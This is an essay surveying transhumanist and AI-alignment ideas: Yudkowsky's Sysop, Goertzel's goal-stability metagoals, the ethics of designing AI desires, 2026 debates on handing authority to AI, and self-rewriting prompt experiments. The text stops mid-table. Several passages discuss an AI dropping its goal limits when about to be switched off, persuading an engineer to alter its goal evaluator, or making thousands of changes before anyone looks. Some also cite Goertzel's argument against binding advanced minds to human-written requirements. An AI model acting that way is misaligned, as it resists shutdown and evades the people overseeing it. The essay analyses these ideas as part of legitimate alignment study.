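*Transhumanism* is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. One of its first organized forms was extropianism. The philosopher Max More launched a journal called *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990, as Cordeiro recounts in *The Principles of Extropy*. "Extropy" is a loose opposite of "entropy" and refers to a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

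*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists "self-transformation" as one of seven principles. By this More meant "continual moral, intellectual, and physical self-improvement" through critical thinking, personal responsibility and experiment. He suggested methods ranging from meditation to drugs and electronics that act on the brain. He included character as well as ability, because he thought evolution had left people with urges towards hostility and domination that they could learn to rise above. He also thought people should work on themselves rather than on others, whom they should influence only by example and argument.

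Transhumanists usually add that everyone should have access to the new abilities, not just a rich elite, but nobody should have to accept them or conform to one idea of a better human being. They commonly cite the eugenics movement as a warning. They also put avoiding human extinction first, since extinction would end any chance of improvement. These values can conflict. About 150,000 people die every day, which is a reason to develop the technology quickly, but rushing a dangerous technology could kill everyone.

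The sense of *Singularity* that mattered to Yudkowsky is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks this desirable and works to bring it about. Wanting it only for oneself was not enough, just as a person who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Someone could be "in it for the godhood", but only if they believed godhood would be available to everyone else too.

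He called the best outcome *Apotheosis*, meaning endless growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality for every human being. He accepted that it might be impossible, for example because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people. A Friendly AI would have such a reason.

### The Transition Guide

In 2001 Yudkowsky called the AI he hoped for a *Transition Guide*. It would be Friendly and powerful enough to affect the world in ways no group of people can. It would have to decide whether to acquire that power and how to use it. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire the power as fast as possible. People fear power because people tend to abuse it, but he regarded this tendency as a product of human evolution that an AI need not share. He admitted that his advice depended entirely on that claim. Even if the claim is true, a powerful AI could still do harm if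 its goal were badly chosen.

He imagined that the transition might go roughly like this:

1. The AI develops the most advanced technology for manipulating matter that it can reach quickly.
2. It builds a guardian, or turns itself into one.
3. It offers everybody a choice. They can become software and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, stay on Earth as they are, or stay for a while to think about it.

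Money would make no difference, since such an AI "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". But people who are software could copy themselves very quickly, and if the AI divided everything equally again after each birth, the shares would soon shrink to almost nothing. Yudkowsky's solution was to divide the solar system once and require anyone who creates a new person to give that person enough to live on. A woman who made 999 copies of herself would have to support them from her own share, and her neighbors would lose nothing.

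Yudkowsky borrowed the word *pedestrians* for people who would refuse such changes. Walking is slower and less comfortable than driving, but drivers still have no right to run pedestrians over. He thought it would be fair to leave Earth to the pedestrians if enough people wanted to stay, since it is a tiny fraction of the matter in the solar system. He knew that many people consider pain and death necessary for growth or meaning. He disagreed, but he wanted the Transition Guide to understand enough philosophy to work out whether he was wrong, or whether each person should decide for themselves.

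### The case for one guardian

In what Yudkowsky called the *Sysop scenario*, after the "system operator" who runs a shared computer, one AI acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People do as they like with their own share but can't use it to coerce anyone. A man who dislikes interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house and got an "illegal operation" error.

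Yudkowsky compared this with the future in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most people are software and live in many independent communities called polises. He thought that if each new seed AI founded a polis with its own idea of what is Friendly, things would end badly whether attack or defense turned out to be stronger.

If attack is stronger than defense, sooner or later one of the AIs will be an aggressor and take over everybody else. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of finding none would be 37% in the first hundred and less than 1% in the first five hundred.

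If defense is stronger than offense, the peaceful polises are safe, but outsiders also can't break into a *hell polis* to help the trillions of victims its rulers create and torture. A Sysop would prevent both such torture and aggression, because every community would depend on it.

A Sysop is as likely to go wrong as any single polis. If attack is stronger than defense, taking that risk once is clearly better than taking it five hundred times. If defense is stronger, the comparison is closer. With a hundred polises of equal size and a 1% risk for each, we should expect about one hell polis. With a Sysop, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that everyone lives in one. The average number of victims is the same, but under a Sysop a single failure harms everyone. A group of polises that inspected one another might avoid both problems, although the inspectors would need much of a Sysop's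 power.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to make this decision. A Sysop was only a subgoal, and a Friendly AI should drop the idea if it would not help. He listed some claims that would count against it:

- Nobody can trust any single entity with so much power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is wrong to build any one moral rule into the whole world, including this one.
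- People who hate Sysops would suffer more frustration than the people in hell polises.

He described all of these as factual statements that would make separate civilizations the Friendly choice. The claim about eggs in one basket is factual, but the claim about imposing a moral rule isn't, and evidence wouldn't settle it. An AI that had to decide the matter would already need moral views.

More's principles fit badly with a Sysop. He wrote that Extropians "seek neither to rule nor to be ruled", and he preferred many social experiments to one central plan. He also criticized the belief that superior forces would deliver progress, because he thought it made people passive. But he accepted strict communities only if their members were free to leave, and the victims in a hell polis could not leave. Somebody would have to enforce their right to leave, and Yudkowsky thought that only a Sysop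 could do this reliably, although nobody could leave the Sysop either.

### Editing one's own desires

People who could edit their own minds might find it hard to judge a change in advance. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. Friends who have become vampires may all say they love it, but you can't know what it would be like for you, and you would have different preferences afterwards.

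Suppose a nurse called Ruth is so upset by her patients' pain that she sleeps badly and makes mistakes. A future treatment permanently reduces this distress by a fifth, and she can repeat it. Ruth thinks a fifth is about right, so she has the treatment. Afterwards she sleeps well and makes fewer mistakes. To her surprise, she has also lost interest in talking to patients and would rather plan the hospital's schedules.

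The new Ruth thinks that removing another fifth of her distress would help even more. If every later version of her makes the same judgment, her distress will fall to 33% of its original level after five treatments and 11% after ten. The original Ruth would have refused a single treatment that removed nine-tenths of it, but she is offered only a fifth at a time and approves each step. By the end she is content and doesn't want to go back, although the original Ruth would have found the result rather sad.

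Ruth could have asked people who had already had the treatment. But if 95% of them are glad they had it, that could be partly because the treatment changed their standards, just as Gandhi might be content after taking the murder pill.

Gandhi knows what his pill does, but Ruth cannot imagine her new life, so the goal-preservation argument does not cover her. Paul suggested that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This approach is sensible for deciding whether to have a child, but poor for a nurse whose patients depend on her compassion and alarming for an AI that controls a city's traffic.

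Some transhumanists answer with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. On this view, Ruth's new values might have been hers all along without her knowing it. But becoming fully acquainted with a calmer life may require the treatment that changes her standards, so we still have to decide whether to rely on her judgment before or after the treatment.

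She could at least guard against drift by comparing each new version of herself with the original instead of the previous one. For example, she might decide never to let her distress fall below 60% of its original level. This would allow two treatments, which leave her at 64%, and rule out a third, which would leave her at 51%. She might regret the limit if she later had a good reason to go further.

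### Where the comparison fails

Ruth can't read her own design, and her brain contains no list of her values. She can't try the treatment on a copy of herself and compare the two, and she has no backup to restore if it goes wrong.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, explained why software is much easier to modify than brains. Somebody who wants a better brain has to find out which change would help and then invent a way to make it in living tissue. An AI only has to find the change, which it can then make by rewriting a file. Cortese also thought that people have to change slowly to feel like the same person afterwards. An AI might not care about that, since evolution has not given it a fear of death.

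These differences make an AI's self-modification safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. An AI could test a new version of itself on a million cases before adopting it, but it could also make 10,000 changes before anyone looked. Ruth changes slowly enough for her friends and colleagues to notice, and if she goes wrong, the harm is mostly limited to one hospital. Today's language models fall in between, since their makers can copy them and restore old versions but can't read their goals directly.

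Another difference is that people usually start with conflicting desires. Ruth wanted to feel less distress before she had any treatment, so changing her feelings was already one of her goals. An AI with a single consistent utility function would have no such wish. People often choose to change their desires, but this is weak evidence that an ideal self-improving AI would do the same. It may be better evidence about an AI with muddled goals.

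### Improving people and AI together

Cortese drew a practical conclusion from the comparison. Instead of building a superintelligence that looks after people, he proposed making people more intelligent at the same rate as the AI. The AI would treat this as a necessary step in its own improvement:

1. It improves itself by a limited amount.
2. It devises a test to compare its intelligence with that of human beings.
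3. It finds a way to raise people to its new level, for example with nanotechnology or changes to the nervous system.
4. It moves on to the next improvement only when they have caught up.

People would be superintelligent only compared with their own past selves, not with anyone else. Cortese thought that roughly equal intelligence would keep power roughly equal too. He also expected many minds working separately to find better answers than one mind with its own biases.

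Cortese's plan needs a goal that survives repeated self-improvement almost as much as Friendly AI does, although he argued that it would avoid this need. The AI would have to keep the goal of waiting for people through every round. If that goal drifted after round five, the AI could leave them behind at round six. The people in his plan would, however, be better able to notice that something had gone wrong.

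It would also be very slow. If each improvement takes the AI a week and each matching treatment for people takes five years to develop and test, ten rounds take about fifty years instead of ten weeks. A project that didn't wait would overtake this one almost immediately. Cortese hoped that people could gradually replace their brains with software, which would make them as easy to modify as an AI, but this requires technology that doesn't exist.

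If some people, the pedestrians, refuse the treatment, the AI must either stop improving, which gives each of them a veto, or leave them behind. Equality also doesn't resolve the argument about the deck of cards, because if everybody is superintelligent and attack is stronger than defense, one aggressor among billions could still be enough.

A less formal version of the idea is still popular. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors" but also supports technology to amplify the human brain.

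### Does a kind guardian leave people free?

Cortese also had an ethical objection to Friendly AI. He thought that even if CEV worked perfectly, it would be wrong to create anything that decides humanity's fate on its behalf, because people want to determine the conditions of their own lives.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, made this objection more precise by using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination. On this account, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at their own discretion, even if they never do. A dog with a kind owner may run around all day, but only because the owner allows it. Citizens of a democracy also live under a powerful government, but they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow argues that people could not challenge or overthrow a superintelligence, so even the friendliest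 one would dominate them.

Sparrow thinks a guarantee that the AI will never *want* to harm people is not enough, because the AI could still harm them if it did want to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and the limit would also lock in any mistakes in the AI's goals.

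Luck (2024) replied in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. That seems at least partly right, given the alternatives that worried Yudkowsky. A victim in a hell polis is far less free than a man whose only restriction is that he can't build a laser and point it at his neighbor. Without a guardian, everyone might live at the mercy of the first aggressor. Sparrow proposed stopping research that could lead to superintelligence, which would avoid both kinds of domination, but only as long as everybody complied.

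A Sysop that people could vote to switch off would be closer to a democratic government. But an aggressor would then have a reason to manipulate the vote or seize the switch, and the Sysop could hardly protect people from someone who controlled it. It is hard to see how the public could easily remove a Sysop without making it possible for an aggressor to do so too.

### The dispute of November 2026

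This question became a public controversy in November 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes Teslo's conversation in San Francisco with an employee of a large AI company. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to end up ruling humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had been in the city for only three weeks and found that many people there held similar views.

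Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take over the running of society the "silent consensus". In October he told a Harvard audience that people agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and urged the audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

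On November 25 Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Supporters of this view often argue by example that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives are at stake. Amodei also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

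Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). A Sysop mainly offers security, so this principle, taken strictly, rules one out.

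Other executives had already opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him on this point, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

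These statements are limited evidence of what the companies will do. All of them sell AI that takes over human work, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, while Axios stood by its report. None of these executives defended rule by AI, at least in public.

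Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposed, and letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought was often desirable. The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Changing a traffic light is a task, but an AI that controls all the lights in a city is also deciding every day how many minutes of delay are worth one life, which is a political question, even if nobody has asked it to. A city council could keep that decision for itself by setting the balance between delay and safety and letting the AI work out the timings. The council would still have to understand the system well enough to notice if the AI wasn't following that balance.

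People could also lose control without accepting a guardian. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work and take part. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and anyone who keeps people involved may lose out to competitors who don't. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Voters could reject a Sysop in a referendum and still end up with little influence, because thousands of offices and companies had each handed a task to AI for a good reason.

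## Whether a growing mind's goals should be allowed to change

Handing a city's decisions to an AI would be even riskier if the AI's goals could change. Friendly AI was an attempt to prevent any change that people would have good reason to regret. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also proposed the measure of self-programming, doubts that anyone can guarantee an AI's goals won't change in such a way, and he doesn't think people should want them to stay fixed.

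In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) described two drives that he expects in any advanced mind. *Individuation* is the drive to survive and remain the same system. *Self-transcendence* is the drive to grow into forms that the mind's earlier versions could not have understood. The two conflict, and an AI whose goals never change favors individuation almost entirely.

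### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel had been working towards this view for twenty years. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked what values should guide a universe that contains minds far beyond ours. He began with happiness, but a universe that maximized only happiness might consist of endless pleasure without thought, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. An AI devoted to happiness and growth might still replace people with something happier and more productive, so he also added choice. He called the result the *Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth*.

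Choice is not absolute under this principle. When two beings want incompatible things, the principle favors the choice that leads to more happiness and growth. If a superintelligence wanted to use the matter in a city to build a vast new civilization, the residents' wish to stay would count, but it might be outweighed. Goertzel wrote that he had a strong personal bias in favor of humanity's survival, but he thought a legacy of joy, growth and freedom mattered much more than whether the human race lasts for millions of years.

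Goertzel's main complaint about Friendly AI was practical. Yudkowsky wanted to preserve "humaneness", roughly what people at their best wish they were. Goertzel suspected that this was too messy to survive repeated self-improvement, and that a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" would not survive either. He expected abstract principles to last longer, especially those that are *attractors*, patterns that a changing system tends to fall into from many different starting points, as water poured anywhere in a basin ends up at the drain. He thought joy, growth and choice were attractors for many kinds of complex system.

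Goertzel hoped to test this intuition on simple self-modifying AIs. Even if it is right, a principle may keep little more than its wording as its meaning changes. An AI traffic controller told to promote growth could keep that goal but go from helping neighborhoods grow to replacing them with data centers. A principle also isn't good just because it lasts. Goertzel thought a lust for power would probably survive self-modification, because it too is simple and abstract.

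He was more cautious than his principle might suggest. He wanted researchers to study AI below human level first and present their findings to the public. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, he would accept what he called "AI Big Brother", a stable AI slightly smarter than people that would stop anyone from building dangerous technology. Research could then continue very slowly.

### GOLEM, a design with a fixed center

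In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) examined goal drift, in which an AI's goals gradually change as an accidental result of changes to its code. He warned readers that, despite the mathematics, he had not proved anything. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed a design that might preserve an AI's initial goals while its intelligence increased radically. Programmers could wrap this design around many different AI systems.

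*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), in which Goertzel summarized his earlier work, lists GOLEM's parts. In a traffic controller, they would work together roughly like this:

1. A database records what the controller has done and what happened on the streets.
2. A search program looks for a better *operating program*, which is the program that runs the lights.
3. A predictor estimates what each candidate would lead to.
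4. A goal evaluator scores those futures by the controller's goals.
5. A "metaprogram" installs the candidate with the best chance of achieving the goals.

The metaprogram can also replace the predictor and the search program. Before it accepts a new predictor, a tester checks how well that predictor would have predicted past events in the database. In the *fixed* version of GOLEM, the goal evaluator, the tester, the metaprogram and the structure of the database never change. The controller can therefore become much cleverer without changing its standard for good traffic.

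The predictor is the weak point, because its record on past traffic is a poor guide to what will happen when a far more capable program runs the lights. Such a program might, for example, persuade an engineer to alter the goal evaluator, which the predictor could not have foreseen from the database. By 2024 Goertzel was making much the same objection to any design with locked parts, writing that a flexible AI would find ways to work around them, or would ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change them.

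In the *adaptive* version, every part can change. Goertzel thought this version would learn better, though it would be harder to prove safe. He also saw an ethical advantage, because he found it "peculiar" to permanently bind an advanced mind to requirements that much less intelligent beings wrote. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), about the AI system his team is building, quotes his prediction for a GOLEM that can update its goals. He saw no rational reason to expect it to become megalomaniacal and suspected it would tend towards compassion, but he gave only his intuition as support.

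### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel's 2024 paper relies on *metagoals*, which are goals about how an agent's other goals may change. With a *goal-stability* metagoal, the AI tries to make each change to its goals smaller than the last. A *moderated-goal-evolution* metagoal lets the goals keep changing but limits the pace. Goertzel hoped an AI would follow such metagoals because they were part of its whole way of thinking, not because a barrier forced it to.

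For goal stability, the AI compares its goals at regular intervals and tries to satisfy this condition:

size of the next change < *c* × size of the last change

Here *c* is a fixed number below 1, and the AI needs some way to measure how different two sets of goals are. Suppose the first revision has size 1 and *c* is ½. The later revisions are at most ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the total drift is at most 2, however many revisions there are. In general, the total drift is at most 1/(1 − *c*) times the size of the first revision. The table gives this maximum for different values of *c*.

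| Ratio *c* | After 10 revisions | After 50 revisions | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

The ratio has to stay below some fixed number less than 1. If the revisions have sizes 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each is smaller than the last, but the total passes 10 after about 12,400 revisions and eventually passes any limit.

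### Stable goals can still be the wrong ones

This metagoal is based on the *contraction mapping theorem*. A contraction is a rule that, applied to any two states, shrinks the distance between them by at least a fixed proportion. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that a contraction leaves exactly one state unchanged. Applying the rule repeatedly leads towards this state, called the *fixed point*, from every starting point.

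For example, suppose a traffic controller's goal is a single number, the minutes of delay it will accept to prevent one minor injury. Each time it revises this goal, it halves the number and adds 5.

| | Start | 1st revision | 2nd revision | 3rd revision | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 100 | 55 | 32.5 | 21.25 | 10 |
| Controller B | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

Each of A's revisions is half the size of the last, so its goal becomes stable, but it moves from 100 minutes to 10. The theorem allows this because it limits the total change to twice the first revision, which was 45 minutes. It also doesn't guarantee that 10 is a good answer. If programmers had carefully chosen 100, their work would have made no difference to the final goal.

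However, an AI can obey the metagoal without being a contraction. Suppose one controller goes from 100 to 99, then 98.5, and settles at 98, while another goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, and settles at 2. Each revision is half the size of the one before, yet the controllers remain far apart. Goertzel, who described his proofs as rough sketches, argued that an AI pursuing the metagoal would probably behave like a contraction on average, but this example shows that his argument needs some further assumption. For people who want an AI to keep its original goals, these controllers are better than a contraction because each stays close to where it began, whereas a contraction removes the effects of the starting point, good or bad.

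Goertzel expected the changes in the AI's goals to shrink to a small, steady level but not stop, because random events would keep altering the goals. He also listed seven ways the argument could fail. For instance, the AI might spend too little effort on the metagoal, a rare event might cause a huge change, or later modifications might bypass the metagoal.

One of these problems is that the measure of difference might miss what matters. If the controller measures change by the number of words altered in its description of good traffic, adding "not" to "pedestrians count" is a tiny revision, even though it reverses the meaning. Goertzel also considered letting the AI improve the measure, using the old measure to judge how far the new one departs from it. But an AI could then adopt a measure that makes large changes look small, and its goals could drift a long way while it obeyed the rule.

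### Slow change without an end

Goertzel thought that goal stability would eventually hold back a very intelligent mind. The world may also change so much that the old goals no longer suit it, as when a city gives up cars but its traffic controller still has the goal of providing parking. Moderated goal evolution is a metagoal that limits each change to some size *k* but lets the changes go on forever. With *k* at 0.01, 10,000 revisions in the same direction could move the goals by 100. The limit therefore slows the change without capping the total. This may give people time to notice a problem, provided they can still do something about it.

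Goertzel described two ways to pursue it. An AI with modest resources could estimate how much its goals might plausibly have changed over some period, and gradually move that figure towards a target. An AI with enormous computing power could instead simulate many possible versions of itself and search for changes that keep it within the limit. The second method draws on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists under certain conditions, though there may be more than one. The conditions are roughly that the AI's possible states stay within bounds, that a mixture of two workable states also works, and that small changes usually have small effects.

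An AI that searches through possible versions of itself has to predict how each would behave. Goertzel argued that it would therefore have a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself. This would be welcome, but a superintelligence that understands itself could still be incomprehensible to people.

He expected real systems to combine the two metagoals, allowing gradual evolution when conditions seemed safe and returning to goal stability when they did not. If an AI's goals went unsatisfied for long enough, it would loosen the limits on changing them, and if it could find no way to survive or grow within those limits, it might set both metagoals aside. These exceptions are worrying because a controller that found accidents hard to prevent would have a reason to adopt an easier goal. An AI that people were about to switch off could also decide that its survival was at stake and drop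 the limits when people most needed them.

### How far Goertzel and Yudkowsky differ

Goertzel compared goal stability to *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. People reach this state by revising their general principles, their judgments about particular cases and their background beliefs until they all support one another. In a machine, this process would be close to Yudkowsky's renormalization. Goertzel thought that AIs seeking such an equilibrium together with many different human communities would come fairly close to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

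Yudkowsky also welcomed changes in values, if the present values would endorse them on reflection. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, he wrote that people can't fulfill their potential "if we reject any progress past the starting point". His 2001 design was meant to revise its own description of Friendliness.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about what counts as an endorsement. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel imagined people who upgrade their brains carefully and let their friends reverse any change that goes badly wrong. Each new version of a person might satisfy the one before it and still seem "bizarre, outrageous or incomprehensible" to a much earlier one. Goertzel accepts this, since a caveman would presumably find much of modern life equally strange. Ruth, the nurse who reduced her distress by a fifth at a time, approved every step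 towards a result she would have refused at the start. Yudkowsky's approach gives the original Ruth's objection much more weight.

CEV makes this contrast less sharp, because the wiser people whom the AI imagines might also be unrecognizable to us. But Goertzel would let minds actually change and then decide for themselves, whereas in CEV the AI only imagines the change, so the original people still exist if it is a mistake.

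Goertzel's 2016 *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* gives a reason not to fear such change. His *Value Evolution Thesis* states that an AI that starts with human-like values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up in roughly the same future states as people who repeatedly raise their own intelligence. If so, an AI's distant descendants would be no stranger than our own. In the IEET essay he added that the AI and the people must both proceed carefully and regard a mind as the same whether it runs on neurons or chips. He acknowledged that tiny differences at the start might lead to enormous ones later, but replied that this would probably be true of people too. Both groups would then end up as a wide range of different minds, which would be consistent with the thesis but hardly reassuring.

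Goertzel also expects intelligence itself to improve an AI's goals. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he called reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a stupid goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only relative to Goertzel's own goals. In his October 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel pointed out that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people can sympathize with a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. Yet in 2004 he had attributed human compassion to life in small tribes, whose members needed one another to survive. A superintelligence would not need people in that way.

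Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI can keep values modeled closely on human ones through radical self-improvement, which is partly a factual question. Goertzel thinks it can't, whereas Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI on the assumption that it could. They also disagree about what would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky would count it as a failure if joyful and free minds replaced humanity against its wishes, but under Goertzel's principle that outcome could in some cases be acceptable.

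### Pei Wang and goals that outlive their purpose

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, doubted that designers could make an intelligent system's goals permanent. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system forms new goals from its experience, and the goals its designers gave it may not remain dominant.

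Muehlhauser replied with the goal-preservation argument and concluded that experience would change an AI's subgoals but not its final goals. That argument assumes the agent can tell which of its goals are final. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, explains why it might not be able to. In his AI system, NARS, a goal that begins as a means to another goal is then processed independently, because remembering where every goal came from would take too much memory and time. Through this process, which Wang called *goal alienation*, a subgoal can become an end in itself and may even get in the way of its original purpose.

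Suppose a traffic controller learns to keep Station Road clear because ambulances use it. The hospital then moves, but the controller still keeps the road clear, which delays ambulances on their new route. In Yudkowsky's 2001 account, the subgoal of keeping the road clear would lose its value as soon as it stopped serving the final goal. In Wang's account, the subgoal may keep its value, and a controller that protects its present goals would then protect this one too.

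Wang did not think goal alienation was all bad. People play games and listen to music for their own sake, whatever purpose these activities once served, and many great scientists and athletes love what they do. He concluded that banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence. That seems too strong, because an AI could occasionally check why it pursues the goals that use the most resources without constantly checking every goal.

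Wang also rejected the approach discussed in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which was to program an AI to want what we want before it improves beyond our control. He doubted that people could agree on what they want, and noted that an AI with perfect goals could still do harm out of ignorance. He thought safety would depend mainly on educating the AI by controlling its experience, especially in its early years. Researchers would have to learn how to do this by working with young AIs, so they could not solve the safety problem beforehand. He admitted that education could not guarantee safety either, and that nobody could control all of an AI's experience.

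One reader thought this was a good reason not to build such a mind, since "children routinely grow up to be awful people". Another replied that most grow up to be average. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The exchange is still fairly relevant, because training a language model on examples of good behavior is in some ways closer to the education Wang described than to writing down a final goal.

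### Is it wrong to choose what a mind wants?

If an AI could be conscious or have interests of its own, making it want what people want would raise a moral question as well as a technical one. The philosopher Steve Petersen defended building intelligent robots that want to serve in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). Suppose a robot has a mind like ours but loves doing laundry. Nobody forces it to work, and it gets what it wants. If its makers had given it different desires, they would arguably have made a different robot, so this one would have little reason to complain that they made its life worse.

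The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would permit genetic engineers to create human beings who love doing laundry. Petersen answered that few ethical theories can easily explain why even this would be wrong, and that their explanations don't apply to robots. For instance, one might say the engineers diverted a human embryo from the life it would otherwise have had, but a robot had no other life ahead of it.

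In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that an AI with the moral importance of a human being should have enough self-respect to appreciate its own worth, and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it. They were especially worried that people would make such AIs cheerfully willing to sacrifice themselves for their makers. One of their examples is a conscious space probe that wants to fly into the sun for science. The probe's consent is weak evidence that it has been treated well, because its makers designed it to consent.

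Every mind gets its first desires from somewhere, and parents also try to raise children who care about others. The probe's design seems wrong because its makers left out any proper concern for itself. A Friendly AI need not lack that concern. Martin Luther King, Yudkowsky's model for a Friendly AI, cared deeply about other people without thinking himself worthless. The demand for freedom is harder for Friendly AI to meet, because an AI free to explore other values might adopt dangerous ones. Moderated goal evolution would give it some of this freedom, but people would bear much of the risk.

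Adam Bales argued in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims found a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and treating AI well, because safety researchers constrain, deceive and alter AIs in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if done to a human being. They recommended looking for measures that serve both aims.

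Schwitzgebel and Garza also suggested avoiding the problem by building only AIs whose moral status is clear, one way or the other. People would then be less likely to treat a person as a tool or make sacrifices for a mere machine. But to follow this advice, developers would need a reliable way to tell which systems have moral status, which nobody has yet.

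## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite themselves

Goertzel expected a mind's goals to change as it grows, but according to the goal-preservation argument, a mind would protect its goals. Since 2025, researchers have let AI systems rewrite their own instructions, principles, memories and code, and have checked how this affected the systems' values or safety.

The goal-preservation argument assumes that an agent can foresee the results of changing itself, that it judges those results by its present goals, and that it can act on its judgment. The experiments cast the most doubt on the assumption about foresight.

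### Models that edit their own instructions

A *system prompt* is a text with standing instructions that a language model reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models from 2024 and 2025 write their own. Each model started with an empty prompt and repeated these steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and drafts a new one.
2. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
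3. It adopts the draft, rejects it, or declares that no further change would help.
4. If it adopts the draft, it leaves a message explaining the change, and the new version starts again.

In a third of the runs the model had to create a better version of itself, in another third a happier version, and in the rest it had no assigned goal. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one to 101.

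The models differed in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, after about three rounds on average. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs. Opus rejected 72% of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected less than 4%.

Their stated values had more in common. Stroganov used a language model to list the values in the first and last prompts of each run, and found honesty, clarity and curiosity in most runs of every model. No model gave itself a value that favored deception, manipulation or power. The wording was less stable. Stroganov also tracked four groups of words, about honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs the model stopped using at least one group.

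To test whether the changes helped, Stroganov sampled changes from the runs in which models were trying to improve. For each change, he generated one answer to a test question with the old prompt and another with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced which. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

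| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
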